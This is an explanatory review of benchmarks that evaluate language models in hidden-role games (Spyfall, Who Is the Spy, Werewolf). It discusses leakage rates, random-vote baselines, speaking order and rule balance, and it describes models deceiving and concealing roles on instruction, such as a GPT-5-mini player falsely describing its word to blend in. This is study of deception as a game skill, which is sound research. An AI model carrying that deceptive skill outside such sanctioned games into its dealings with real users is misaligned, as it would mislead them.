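A leakage rate of zero means that a model never gave the secret away explicitly, but its answers could still be easy to decode. "We submerge at dawn" would count as no leak, although it leaves the spy only one sensible guess. Spies guessed the original places in English correctly 67.3% of the time, even though five of the six models almost never leaked them. It would be better to show each answer to a separate model and record how far the answer narrows the list of possible secrets, as *SNEAK* does for single hints.

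The rates also depend on the prompt and the settings, so a leakage rate should be quoted with its prompt. Qwen3 30B, with step-by-step reasoning on, leaked in under 1% of games. Qwen3 32B, a similar model that He and colleagues ran with reasoning off, was one of the six that named the place in at least 19% of games. Wibowo and colleagues also gave their players detailed warnings, such as not to say "patient" when the place is a hospital.

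Llama's low leakage rate in Egyptian Arabic is probably not a sign of discretion, since Llama did worst in that language and a game that ends early because of a broken reply leaves less time to leak. The leakage rates imply about 27 leaked games in English, but a separate breakdown of how spies guessed after a leak covers 125, possibly because the two counts use different definitions. This discrepancy makes differences of a point or two unreliable, but the contrast between Llama and the Gemini models is large enough to hold despite it.

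A spy can miss the secret even when another player says it. In one Indonesian game, the secret was Bika Ambon, a cake. A non-spy asked whether people could find Bika Ambon at festivals in Java, but the spy guessed a different cake.

### How the games ended

| Ending | Winner | Games | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spy guesses correctly | Spy | 3,257 | 36.2% |
| Spy guesses wrongly | Non-spies | 2,917 | 32.4% |
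| Majority votes for the spy | Non-spies | 716 | 8.0% |
| Majority votes for an innocent player | Spy | 363 | 4.0% |
| A non-spy quits | Spy | 1,289 | 14.3% |
| The spy quits | Non-spies | 458 | 5.1% |

Spies won 54.5% of all games, but only 49.9% of those that did not end with a player quitting, usually over a badly formatted reply. The forfeit rule favours the spy because a formatting error by any of the four non-spies loses the game for their whole team. The spies' overall advantage therefore comes from formatting errors and is not evidence that these models are better at hiding than at finding the spy.

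More than two thirds of the games ended with a guess, and the typical game ended on the sixth turn, the first on which the spy could guess. The guess comes before the vote, so a spy who guesses at once never faces one. In those games, the result depends on how much the other players gave away and how well the spy used it, and hardly at all on how suspicious the spy sounded. This version of Spyfall therefore mainly tests inference, even though it is a hidden-role game.

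The spies also guessed too soon. The prompt told them to wait until they had narrowed the list to one location, yet 47% of their guesses were wrong. A spy who waits may be voted out, so it should guess once its chance of being right exceeds its chance of winning by playing on. Votes ended few games, which suggests that waiting was often safer than the spies' play implied.

When a majority formed, it was right twice as often as wrong, voting against spies 716 times and against innocent players 363 times. Most of the skill came from the two Gemini models, whose non-spies voted for the spy about 70% of the time, compared with 25% for random voting. Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B did worse than random. In the four-player games of He and colleagues, GPT-5-mini's non-spies voted for the spy 60% of the time, compared with 36% to 39% for random voting.

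### Vote dispersion and why strong spies lost

To score how well a spy avoids suspicion even when no majority forms, Wibowo and colleagues use vote dispersion:

*D* = *H* × (1 − *V*).

Here *V* is the share of votes that go to the spy, and *H* is the Shannon entropy of the votes, −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share that goes to player *i*. Entropy is zero when everyone votes for the same player, and it grows as the votes spread out. If two of four voters choose the spy and the other two choose different innocent players, *H* is 1.5, *V* is 0.5, and *D* is 0.75. *D* is 2 if the four votes go to four different innocent players, and 0 if all four go to the spy.

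The formula has a serious flaw because vote dispersion measures confusion but not successful framing. If all four votes go to the same innocent player, the spy wins, but *H* and *D* are both 0, so the spy gets the same score as one whom everyone has identified.

Dispersion and wrong convictions did not always rise together. Gemini 2.5 Flash (1.095) and Qwen3 30B (1.070) had the highest dispersion as spies, just above Gemini 2.5 Pro (1.037), and Llama had the lowest (0.721). But in the three languages other than English, Gemini 2.5 Pro's opponents wrongly convicted one of their own in 6.5% of games, against 2.0% for Flash and 0.7% for Qwen3 30B, the lowest rate of any model. Qwen3 30B's rate is low partly because it often guesses early, which leaves little time for a wrong conviction. A tester should report *V* and the rate of wrong convictions separately and omit the combined score.

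The Gemini models still lost some votes as spies, and the researchers read a random 20 of those games to find out why. Most often, the spy had given a vague or wrong answer when the other players' answers were specific. In one game the secret was Binus, an Indonesian private university known for its high fees. When asked about the cost, the spy said it depended on one's perspective, which no one who knew the university would say. This fits the last row of the table for Ben's answers, where even a vague reply brings heavy suspicion if it doesn't fit the secret.

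Some spies also fished for information too openly. When the secret was Peking University, one spy asked who mainly used the place after the other players had already made it clear that it was academic. Other spies accused an innocent player, who then turned the group against them. Twenty games are enough to identify such mistakes but too few to measure how much each one matters. Spies who escaped may have made the same mistakes, and the researchers did not check a matching sample of those games.

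### Four copies of one model

The non-spies in these games are four instances of the same model. They can't see each other's private reasoning, but because they have the same training, they will tend to find the same clue natural and the same player odd. Gemini 2.5 Pro's non-spies voted almost as a block, with an average vote entropy of 0.14, compared with 1.28 for Llama's. Agreement among four copies may be weaker evidence than agreement among four people who reason independently, because it may be closer to one opinion counted four times. If so, a majority rule gives an innocent player little protection.

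The spy is also the only player running on a different model. If Gemini's non-spies notice that one player writes differently from the rest, they can catch the spy without understanding anything about the location. Wibowo and colleagues acknowledge that identical teammates may behave alike, but they did not test mixed teams. The other Spyfall results, from He and colleagues, have the same limitation because each side again uses a single model. A simple test would add games in which the spy is a fifth copy of the same model, and others in which every player runs on a different model. If the spy's chances change a lot, style is giving the spy away.

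### Knowledge mixed with strategy

The percentages below show how often spies guessed correctly.

| Language | Original places | Local places | Local food |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 67.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Indonesian | 67.1% | 49.6% | 40.9% |
| Chinese | 64.2% | 54.5% | 51.6% |
| Egyptian Arabic | 59.5% | 33.8% | 24.4% |

The table suggests that most of the spies' fall to 24.4% comes from the change of list, not the change of language. They do about 8 points worse when the same 30 places are translated from English into Egyptian Arabic, and another 35 points worse when the language stays the same but the places are replaced with Egyptian food. Some of that drop may not reflect ignorance, since the researchers chose foods and places that resemble others on the same list so that one broad hint wouldn't settle the game.

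Ignorance among the non-spies can also mislead a spy who reasons well. The secret in some games was Loloh Cemcem, a traditional Indonesian drink, which spies guessed correctly only 9% of the time. Some weaker non-spies did not know what it was and answered as though it were fried food. The spy guessed wrong based on these false clues, so the non-spies scored a win because of their ignorance.

Wrong guesses like this help to explain why the ratings change so little when a list is hard for every model, since a hard list can hurt a model as the spy but help it as a non-spy. In Egyptian Arabic, Gemini 2.5 Pro won 49% of its spy games by a correct guess when the list had the original places, and 25% when it had unfamiliar food. Its non-spy wins from opponents' wrong guesses rose from 34% to 60%.

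The mixture is useful to the researchers, who wanted to test languages and cultures as well as strategy. Qwen3 30B won 58% of its games as the spy with Chinese food and 39% with Egyptian food, which plausibly reflects what it learned in training. But the mixture makes it harder to measure concealment alone. A tester who wants to do that should use the original places in a language all the models handle well, and ask each model beforehand to describe every place on the list. The tester should separately count games about a place that one side can't describe.

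### An earlier study in English

In *Fine-Grained and Thematic Evaluation of LLMs in Social Deduction Game* (2024; published in *IEEE Access* in 2025), Kim, Seo and Kim renamed Spyfall "SpyGame" so that models would be less able to draw on advice about it in their training data. The models played only in English, with seven players and seven places. The researchers scored only the spy because they judged that a non-spy's results depend too much on teammates. Each of four models played the spy 21 times against a strong team of GPT-4 copies and 21 times against a weak team of Llama 2 copies, for 168 games in all.

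The models are now of historical interest only, and with 21 games per cell the margin of error is about 22 percentage points, so the scoring method is more useful than the results. Llama 2 had a higher win rate against the strong team than GPT-3.5, 52% to 33%, but it never made a guess that counted. It won only when the others voted for the wrong player and lost only when they caught it. GPT-3.5 worked out the location in 29% of its games but lowered its win rate by guessing in nearly all of them. *Multicultural Spyfall* rates both sides against many opponents, but its single rating would not distinguish between these two kinds of spy.

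Kim and colleagues also score separately the games in which a non-spy named the place and those in which the spy had to infer it. Against the strong team, GPT-4 inferred the place in 62% of games, Gemini Pro 1.0 in 30% and Llama 2 in none. This separation matters a great deal when non-spies give the place away, because a spy who then wins has shown little skill at inference. The non-spies named the place in 125 of 729 remarks. In a game set on an aeroplane, for example, one asked about the maximum speed of an aeroplane.

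The researchers also read the spies' private reasoning and found a mistake that win rates would not show. In 59 of 506 reasoning steps, the spy treated its own earlier remarks as evidence from someone else. For example, a Llama 2 spy playing as Player4 concluded that the place was an office because Player4 had described it as well lit. The researchers suspect that the spies were confused because the players' names differed by only a single digit. Using more distinct names is an easy precaution for any test harness.

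Their most useful idea for a future Spyfall test is the private guess. From the second turn on, the spy told the program which place it suspected and rated its certainty out of ten. The program announced the guess and ended the game only if the rating was nine or higher. A tester could let play continue after a confident guess, so that every spy faces several votes. The log would then separately record the turn on which the spy worked out the place and how long the spy avoided conviction.

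## Testing anomaly detection when the odd player does not know it

In Spyfall, the spy learns its role from its card, but in Who Is the Spy, also called Undercover, nobody starts out knowing their role. Each player privately receives a word, which is the same for everyone except the odd player, who gets a similar one. Players take turns describing their word in a sentence without saying it, then vote someone out. The majority wins by voting out the odd player, who wins by surviving. According to *Leveraging Word Guessing Games to Assess the Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2023), the Chinese television show *Happy Camp* created the game in 2012.

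Versions differ on whether players may lie about their word. The rules in *Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026) forbid descriptions that contradict a player's own card, so an odd player can only hide by describing features that both words share. The rules in *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (2025) let players describe a word they don't have, so only this second version can test outright lying.

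### One round, step by step

Ana, Ben and Carla have the word "violin", and Dmitri, who speaks last, has "guitar". Before anyone speaks, his chance of being the odd one is 25%. Suppose a description sounds wrong to him 10% of the time when the speaker has his word, and 50% of the time when the speaker has the other word.

Ana says, "An orchestra has dozens of them." That is a strange thing to say about a guitar, so Dmitri suspects that he and Ana have different words. But he can't tell which of them is the odd one, so the chance of being the odd player rises to 42% for each of them.

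Ben says, "Beginners make it screech." If Ana were the odd one, Ben would also have "guitar" and would be unlikely to say this. Two wrong-sounding descriptions have a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if Dmitri is the odd one, 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 if Ana is, 0.05 if Ben is, and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if Carla is. Dmitri's estimate for himself is now

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.01) ≈ 0.69.

Carla then says, "The best ones are three hundred years old."

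| Dmitri's estimate of who is odd | Dmitri | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone speaks | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| After Ana | 42% | 42% | 8% | 8% |
| After Ben | 69% | 14% | 14% | 3% |
| After Carla | 89% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

Dmitri should not start imitating the others as soon as he suspects he is the odd player, because if he is ordinary, imitation makes him look odd to the teammates who share his word. Suppose an honest description gives him a 70% chance of winning if he is ordinary and 20% if he is odd, while imitation gives him 40% in both cases. If *p* is his chance of being the odd one, his chance of winning with an honest description is 0.7 − 0.5*p*, which falls below 0.4 once *p* passes 60%. With these numbers, imitation becomes the better choice after Ben speaks.

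He also has to work out what to imitate. After Ana's description the other word could be "trumpet", but after Carla's it is probably "violin". Dmitri says, "You have to tune it first," which is true of both instruments. By the same arithmetic, Carla gives him a 30% chance of being the odd player, the same chance she gives Ana and Ben. If he had said, "People strum it round a campfire," she would have given him 65%.

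### The Impostor Game and random voting

If Dmitri had spoken first, he would have had nothing to go on, so a late seat should help the odd player. We can check this with a large 2025 experiment, *Who's the Impostor?*, in which Fu had nine models play 90,720 games of the Impostor Game, a version with four players and one impostor. The impostor's win rate ranged from 27.8% to 69.0%.

Impostors would escape more than 69% of the time if everyone voted at random, so that rate does not show skilled hiding. If four players vote at random and ties are broken at random, each player is eliminated a quarter of the time, so the impostor escapes in 75% of games. If a tie eliminates nobody, the impostor escapes in 81%. The voters therefore got some information from the descriptions even where impostors did best.

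Fu also reports a correlation of about 0.61 between how accurately models detected the impostor and how well they did, with *p* = 0.17, so a correlation this strong would turn up about one time in six even if the two were unrelated. The 90,720 games don't help much because the correlation compares nine models and so has only nine data points. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.9, which is compatible with a strong link or with none. A standard test on nine points would give *p* ≈ 0.08, still above the usual threshold of 0.05, so Fu probably used a different test or fewer points. Even a firm correlation would not be surprising, since ordinary players win by voting for the impostor.

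Impostors who spoke in the middle or late did slightly worse than those who spoke early, by 1.11 percentage points (95% interval 0.55 to 1.64). This suggests that they made little use of what earlier players had said, although late speakers may also attract more suspicion for some other reason.

### Earlier results against the same baseline

Three older tests used the same basic game. *Leveraging Word Guessing Games* introduced SpyGame (unrelated to Kim and colleagues' renamed Spyfall), in which one model played the odd player against three copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo. *GameEval* (2023) matched GPT-4, ChatGPT and Text-Davinci-003 against each other in six-player games. *WiS* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced an online platform where ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, played six-player games with up to three votes.

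The odd player has to survive a different number of votes in each test, so we can't compare the win rates without knowing what they would be under random voting. The table assumes that every vote removes someone.

| Test | Players | Votes to survive | Odd player's wins with random voting | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impostor Game (Fu) | 4 | 1 | 75% | 27.8–69.0% |
| SpyGame | 4 | 2 | 50% | 16–33% |
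| *GameEval* | 6 | 4 | 33% | 10–70% |
| WiS (Hu and colleagues) | 6 | 3 | 50% | 8–47% |

Some odd players beat the baseline only in *GameEval*. GPT-4 survived in 70% of games against Text-Davinci-003 and 48% against ChatGPT, whereas ChatGPT survived in only 10% against GPT-4. GPT-4's survival rates probably reflect weak voters as much as its skill at hiding.

The WiS win rates for the odd player come from too few games to rank models by how well they hide. Each model played about 90 games, but judging by the percentages, Doubao was the odd player in only 13 and won one (7.7%), while GPT-4o won seven of 17 (41.2%).

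Models may also vote for reasons unrelated to the descriptions. In a SpyGame test of this, every player said only a row of dots. The first speaker received 32% of the votes and the last speaker 20%. When the prompt listed three candidates, models chose the second only 7% of the time. This easy check is worth repeating before any new test, and so is shuffling both the seats and the list of candidates.

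### Whether models notice that they are the odd one

SpyGame also tested self-recognition directly. Before the first vote, the researchers asked the odd player to name the spy, with itself as an option. The four models named themselves 14% to 23% of the time, no better than the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4 did so 17% of the time despite having the highest win rate, so its wins don't show that it had worked out its role. It did win less often when the researchers removed the step in which it guessed the other players' word (26% instead of 33%), but with about 100 games per condition that difference could be chance.

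In 2026, He and colleagues had ten models play Undercover in games with four majority players and two odd ones. Only GPT-5-mini switched to describing the majority's word after hearing the others. In one game, the majority had "telescope" and two GPT-5-mini players had "microscope". After another player mentioned an observatory, the first of the two said it would take the item to an observatory to study distant objects in the sky. This was a false description of a microscope, and the pair went on to win.

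Odd players who blended in like this were eliminated in the first round 19% of the time, against 37% for those who kept describing their own word. Imitation probably helped, but this comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The imitators were copies of GPT-5-mini, the strongest model, and they never faced GPT-5-mini voters because the tournament had no self-play. When GPT-5-mini played itself, the odd side won only 7% of 30 games.

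Finding the odd player was much easier for strong models. GPT-5-mini cast 99% of its majority-side votes for an odd player and GPT-4o cast 88%, compared with 33% to 44% for random voting. Three of the four smallest models were not reliably better than random.

Training can improve detection without making models much better at hiding. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, Qwen3-4B first learned from winning players' turns and then practised Undercover and two other hidden-role games, with a reward for winning. Across six games, practice raised its win rate on the majority side from 41% to 57% against Qwen3.8-27B, an opponent it had not trained against. Its win rate on the hidden side stayed at 37.5%. These figures pool several games, so the results for Undercover alone might differ.

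### Prompting models to reason in stages

*Exploring Large Language Models for Word Games* (Wei, Chen and Xu, 2025) tested whether telling a small model, GLM4-9b-Flash, to reason step by step would help it. The model played all four seats in 100 games per condition.

In the judging stage, the model inferred each player's word, including its own, before deciding who was odd. The prompt left out the model's own word so that the model would not assume it was in the majority. In the describing stage, the model began with basic features and later added details that nobody had mentioned. In the disguise stage, a player that thought it was the spy looked for an ordinary player with a similar description, guessed that player's word and described what the two words had in common.

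| Condition | Spy voted out | Ordinary player voted out | Tie | Ordinary players' votes that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stages | 7% | 68% | 25% | 66.7% |
| Judging | 72% | 13% | 15% | 20% |
| Judging and describing | 81% | 15% | 4% | 16.7% |
| Judging, describing and disguise | 75% | 22% | 3% | 25% |
| Random voting (calculated) | 18.5% | 55.6% | 25.9% | 66.7% |

The jump from 7% to 72% is large partly because the first prompt allowed only a number from 1 to 4 as an answer, so the model could not reason before voting. With that prompt, its votes were wrong exactly as often as random ones. Most current models reason before they answer, so they are unlikely to improve as much.

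The disguise stage lowered the ordinary players' win rate by six points, which is within the margin of error, but it did work in some games. In one, a player with the word "cantaloupe" decided that it was the spy, described a sweet, juicy fruit with a mainly green skin, and beat three players with "watermelon".

But spies often changed their minds about their own role after disguising themselves. One player with "car", in a group with "plane", said that the object had seats and could carry several people. It later concluded that it was not the spy, while a player with "plane" concluded that it was itself the spy. The descriptions were so vague that even the spy could not tell whose word was different. The harness should therefore show each player its own earlier private estimates and mark which of its descriptions it meant as a disguise.

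On the WiS platform, Hu and colleagues told a majority player to explain its suspicions to the other players. GPT-4o voted more accurately with this instruction, but Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B voted less accurately and their side won less often. The researchers think the weaker models' bad arguments misled their teammates. A tester who wants to measure an individual player's reasoning should keep that reasoning private.

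### What the design isolates

In Who Is the Spy, every player can give an honest first description, because even the odd player may think it is in the majority. A vote at that point tests whether models can spot a mismatch in content. In Spyfall and Werewolf, the hidden player has instructions to deceive, so the others might identify it by a change in style.

The game also tests working out one's own role separately from hiding it, which Spyfall can't do. An odd player may describe its word very well and lose because it never realised it should stop doing so. Both games still involve a trade-off between proving that one knows the word and revealing it.

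The final result does not separate these abilities, since an odd player can survive without ever suspecting its role. To separate them, the harness can privately ask every player after each description how likely it is to be the odd one, then check whether that player's next description moves towards the majority's word. The harness has to ask ordinary players too, because a model that always named itself would score 100% if only the odd player were asked, as in SpyGame. A few games in which everyone has the same word would show how easily a model wrongly concludes that it is the odd one.

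### The word pair sets the difficulty

In the violin example, we assumed that a description of the other word sounds wrong half the time. If the words are so close that this happens only 15% of the time, compared with 10% for a player's own word, three wrong-sounding descriptions raise Dmitri's estimate to just 43%, and he would rarely hear three. How perceptive a model seems could therefore depend on which pair of words is used.

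The ten word pairs in *Inferring Latent Intentions* include lip balm and lip cream, ethics and morality, and two families of spiders. A model that fails on the spiders may not know enough about them. In one *GameEval* game with "BMW" and "Benz", a player heard clues about German engineering and luxury that fitted both brands. It voted for someone who seemed to be repeating another player, but the suspect had the same word as the voter.

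Difficulty can also depend on which word the odd player gets. Another of the ten pairs is "sweet orange" and "navel orange". A navel orange is a kind of sweet orange, so a player given "sweet orange" can describe it honestly and fit in, while a player given "navel orange" may mention the navel and stand out. SpyGame tested each of its 50 pairs with the odd player given each word in turn, but *GameEval* always gave the odd player the same word from each of its 11 pairs.

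A tester can measure how hard a word pair is in advance by collecting honest descriptions of both words and asking a separate model which word each description refers to. If the model is right only about half the time, the words are too similar for the pair to reveal anything about the players, while a pair it always gets right will hardly distinguish one competent voter from another.

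## Setting up a fair Werewolf match

Werewolf is played under many different rules, which vary on points such as who speaks last and what happens after a tied vote. Some choices favour the villagers or the werewolves, and a tester can allow for that by having every model play both sides equally often. Others favour a particular seat or even a particular name, so the tester has to shuffle seats and names between games.

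### Players and special roles

Werewolf Arena (Bailis et al., 2024) uses eight players: two werewolves, a seer, a doctor and four plain villagers. *Game Arena* uses the same lineup. The AIWolf Contest, a competition for programs that play Werewolf, runs games with 5 and with 13 players. Smaller games take fewer model calls but may end after one or two votes, which leaves players less time to expose a lie.

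Special roles give the villagers hard evidence to argue about, but they also make the result depend heavily on one player. Bailis and colleagues simulated games in which the seer names every werewolf it finds and all the villagers believe it. They report that the villagers won 100% of these games, which must be too high, because in the program they printed, the werewolves kill the seer on the first night about 15% of the time. Still, a seer whom everyone believes clearly gives the villagers a huge advantage, so a match with a seer largely tests whether the seer can convince the other players and whether a werewolf can prevent that.

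The doctor keeps such a seer alive. Foaster's Werewolf benchmark, which has only six players, replaces the doctor with a witch, who has two single-use potions, one to save the werewolves' victim and one to kill a player. The witch therefore can't protect the seer every night.

### What villagers would win by chance

A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing what it would be under random voting. For example, a game might have eight players, two of them werewolves, and no special roles. The werewolves kill a villager every night, starting on the first, and each day the group removes one living player at random. Let *V*(*w*, *v*) be the villagers' chance of winning on a morning when *w* werewolves and *v* villagers are alive. *V* is easiest to calculate by working backward from the end of the game.

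With one werewolf and two villagers left, the villagers have a single chance. If they miss, one werewolf faces one villager and has won.

*V*(1, 2) = 1/3

With one werewolf and four villagers, they may hit at once. If they miss, the night kill leaves one werewolf and two villagers.

*V*(1, 4) = 1/5 + (4/5 × 1/3) = 7/15

With two werewolves and three villagers, a miss loses the game. A hit and a night kill again leave one werewolf and two villagers.

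*V*(2, 3) = 2/5 × 1/3 = 2/15

The first night kill leaves two werewolves and five villagers. The first vote has a 2/7 chance of eliminating a werewolf, and after the next night the game is in one of the two positions just worked out.

*V*(2, 5) = (2/7 × 7/15) + (5/7 × 2/15) = 24/105 = 8/35

So the villagers win 8 games in 35, or about 23%. *A mathematical model of the Mafia game* (Migdał, 2010) uses the same baseline, because villagers in the majority can always choose whom to eliminate by lottery. Villagers who win less than 23% of their games under these rules would have done better to ignore the discussion and use the lottery.

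The same calculation for other group sizes, still with two werewolves, gives an odd pattern.

| Players at the start | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers' wins with random votes | 13.3% | 8.3% | 22.9% | 15.6% | 29.8% |

Adding a villager to an eight-player game lowers the villagers' chance of winning. Games with eight and nine players both allow at most three votes, and the extra villager is one more innocent person to vote out by mistake. Migdał found this odd–even effect for games of any size. The effect makes win rates from a seven-player test and an eight-player test hard to compare directly.

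The ending rule can matter even more. If the werewolves win only when they outnumber the villagers, rather than when the numbers are equal, the villagers' chance of winning a seven-player game with random votes rises from 8.3% to 37.5%. In an eight-player game the change makes no difference, because the numbers become equal only after a day vote and the werewolves then kill someone that night. Foaster's page gives each rule in a different place, so anyone repeating that test should check the code.

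Bailis and colleagues simulated 100,000 games with the same number of players and werewolves but no exchange of information, and the villagers won 1.2% of them, far below the 23% baseline. Their rules require a majority of all votes to remove a player, and random votes seldom produce one. Their simulated werewolves also never vote for each other. The safest baseline for a new test is therefore a simulation of its own rules, with random choices in place of the models.

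### Who speaks, and when

In *Game Arena*, the players speak in a fixed rotation for at most two rounds a day, and the order shifts from one day to the next. Everyone gets the same number of turns, which makes models easy to compare, but a player may have to wait through several speeches before answering an accusation. Rotation also can't even out the speaking positions within a single game, because an eight-player game with a death every night and every day is over after three days, so the tester still has to shuffle the seats between games. The logs are also worth checking, since at least one viewer of the public matches has reported players bidding for turns and speaking out of the stated order.

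In Werewolf Arena, players bid before each speech for the chance to speak. Each player picks a number from 0 (would rather listen) to 4 (must answer someone who has just addressed them). The highest bidder speaks, and ties are settled by a draw that favours players the last speaker mentioned. About 40% of the bids from players who had just been mentioned were 4s, so an accused player often has a chance to reply at once.

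Unlike rotation, bidding shows how well a model chooses when to speak, but it also gives a talkative model more turns. In ten games between GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024, GPT-4's werewolves spoke 3.13 times a round and Gemini's 1.75 times. Bailis and colleagues think this helped Gemini's villagers, who had more speeches in which to spot a werewolf. Bidding also adds many model calls. If seven survivors bid before each of eight speeches, the first day takes 56 extra calls.

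A third possibility is a chat without turns. In *Time to Talk*, Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025) put a language model into such a chat with human players. Their program repeatedly prompts the model to either send a message or wait, and it delays each message by about a second per word to imitate typing. This format is the natural choice for games with people. In a contest between models, the model on the fastest server could answer every accusation first unless the harness adds a similar delay.

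*Beyond What to Say* (2026) points out that most Werewolf agents so far have been given a turn and decided only what to say. Foaster gives players some control over when they speak. Each player chooses to defend, attack or analyse, defences are heard first, and anyone may pass. The AIWolf Contest draws a new random order for every round, so a player may speak twice in a row or wait through eight other speeches. For ranking models, rotation with shuffled seats is the better default because it gives every model equal time.

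*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) measured how much speaking order matters. Its game, Mini-Mafia, has four players, but one villager dies before anyone speaks. That leaves a mafioso, a detective who knows who the mafioso is, and a villager who has to decide which of them to believe. The three talk for two rounds in random order and then vote. Ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.1 8B, played 14,000 games.

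| Role | Wins overall | Wins when speaking last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective | 64.6% | 71.7% | +7.1 points |
| Mafioso | 35.4% | 41.5% | +6.0 points |
| Villager | 64.6% | 63.6% | −1.0 point (within chance) |

The overall figures include the games in which that role spoke last. The detective's gain is about 11 points when measured against only the games in which someone else spoke last.

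Speaking last may be less of an advantage in a larger game. Bailis and colleagues took trial votes after every speech and found that, on average, a majority had settled on one player between the second and fifth speeches. If that holds for current models, early speakers in an eight-player game have more influence than late ones. Shuffling the seats addresses the bias whether it favors early or late speakers.

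### Voting order and ties

*Game Arena* collects votes one at a time and in the open. This gives the other players evidence, because Hugo has to decide in front of everyone whether to abandon Felix. But later voters can follow earlier ones, so a correct vote may show only that a model went along with the group. In Mini-Mafia, players vote without seeing each other's votes, which are revealed afterwards. This keeps the evidence and gives a cleaner measure of each voter's judgement. In *Even More Deception* (2026), a study based on Werewolf Arena, votes stay secret throughout, so Hugo could vote against the village every day without the other players knowing.

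The werewolves also have to agree on a victim. In *Game Arena*, the second werewolf to vote sees the first one's choice and can match it. *Even More Deception* has one werewolf choose, because its werewolves can't talk to each other and might fail to agree.

If the day's vote is tied, the harness can remove one of the tied players at random. This keeps the game moving and gives the villagers some chance of removing a werewolf, but the result depends on luck. If the harness removes nobody instead, villagers who can't agree lose that day's chance to remove a werewolf, so the werewolves have a reason to split the vote. But skipping a vote is not always bad for the villagers. With one werewolf and three villagers alive, a random vote gives them one chance in four. If they skip it, the werewolf kills someone that night, and a random vote the next day gives them one chance in three.

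Other tests give one player extra power. Foaster's players elect a mayor, who breaks ties. The organisers added the election because players otherwise have little to discuss on the first day. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), an elected sheriff has 1.5 votes, sets the speaking order and speaks last. After a tie, the tied players speak again and everyone revotes, and a second tie removes nobody. An election produces evidence early, but a werewolf who wins it gets a large advantage for the rest of the game, so the match partly measures skill at winning elections.

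### Game Arena's balance tests

*Game Arena* tested four sets of rules by having Gemini 3 Pro Preview play all eight seats in 500 games per set. The margin of error on each win rate is about four percentage points.

| Rule set | First speaker and voter | After a tie | Doctor may protect itself | Doctor may protect the same player twice running | Villagers' wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Random | Random removal | Yes | Yes | 73.4% |
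| No self-protection | Random | Random removal | No | Yes | 72.4% |
| Fixed order | Fixed | Nobody leaves | No | Yes | 60.6% |
| Final rules | Rotates | Nobody leaves | No | No | 56.7% |

The organisers attribute the villagers' 73.4% win rate to a simple plan. Greta announces on the first day that she is the seer, and the doctor, who stays hidden, protects her every night. The werewolves can't kill her, and she reveals another player's role each morning. The werewolves lose unless they find the doctor or persuade the village that Greta is lying.

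Two of the changes weaken the doctor. It can no longer protect itself, so it dies if the werewolves work out who it is, and it can't protect the same player two nights in a row, so it has to leave Greta exposed every other night. Under the new tie rule, a tied village vote removes nobody, and two werewolves who disagree on a target kill nobody. The first speaker and first voter rotate so that no seat has the best position every day.

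Together these changes brought the villagers' share down to 56.7%, but the tests don't show which of them mattered. Banning self-protection made no measurable difference. The largest drop, 11.8 points, came when the organisers changed the tie rule and the speaking order at the same time, so either could be responsible. They added the ban on repeated protection, the rule aimed most directly at Greta's plan, only at the last step, along with the rotating order. The villagers' share then fell by 3.9 points, which could be chance. Anyone adapting these rules could isolate each effect by changing one rule at a time.

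A lopsided game can still rank models if every model plays both sides. The changes are useful because a plan that nearly always works leaves little to test. A model that has learned to announce itself as seer on the first day would score well without much persuasion or deduction.

Self-play only approximates a test of true balance, which would mean equal chances when both sides play as well as possible. Nobody can compute the best strategy for a game played in open conversation. The 56.7% figure applies to Gemini 3 Pro Preview playing against itself. If that model detects lies better than it tells them, the villagers will look favoured even when the rules are even. Eight copies of one model may also find the same arguments convincing, which a group of different models would not.

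Results from He and colleagues show how much a game's balance depends on the players. In The Resistance, where hidden spies try to sabotage the group's missions, random play gives both sides an equal chance of winning. When language models played, the spies had the advantage, except with GPT-5-mini, where their opponents had it. In the same study's version of Werewolf, eight of the ten models were stronger as werewolves, whereas self-play in *Game Arena* favoured the villagers. A tester should therefore report the random baseline and the self-play results of more than one model.

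Self-play also needs enough games. Bailis and colleagues called Werewolf Arena balanced because the villagers won between 40% and 60% of games in self-play for every model except GPT-3.5. But each model played itself only five times, so that range means two or three wins. Villagers with a true win rate of 73% would still get that result 38% of the time.

### What the players can see

Suppose Felix is falsely claiming to be the seer. If the village votes out Greta, the real seer, and the moderator reveals her role, everyone knows that Felix lied. If her role stays hidden, he can keep up the claim for the rest of the game. *Game Arena* reveals the role of every player who dies, which suits a test of reasoning from evidence and lets the villagers work out how many werewolves are left. Hiding the roles is better for testing whether a model can keep up a lie for days. The rules must also settle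 who gets last words. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, players whom the village votes out may make a final speech, but the werewolves' victims may not, so a seer who dies at night can't pass on any findings they haven't already shared.

The moderator should also say as little as possible about a failed attack. In one Foaster game, after a night with no deaths, a werewolf played by Kimi-K2 asked why the werewolves had chosen a quiet player like Alice. Only the werewolves and the witch could have known the target. Alice noticed at once, and the werewolf had to claim to be the witch. If the moderator had named the target that morning, the villagers would have missed this clue.

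Giving every model the full record of the game is fairest, because each can then check who contradicted whom. When the record is too long for a model, the *Game Arena* harness keeps the latest 75% and tries again, repeating the cut if necessary. This first deletes the opening of the game, which may contain claims that a werewolf later contradicts. Bailis and colleagues instead had each model summarise the debate after every round, which takes less compute but makes the result depend on how well the model summarises. Whichever method a tester uses, the log should show what text each player was given at each vote.

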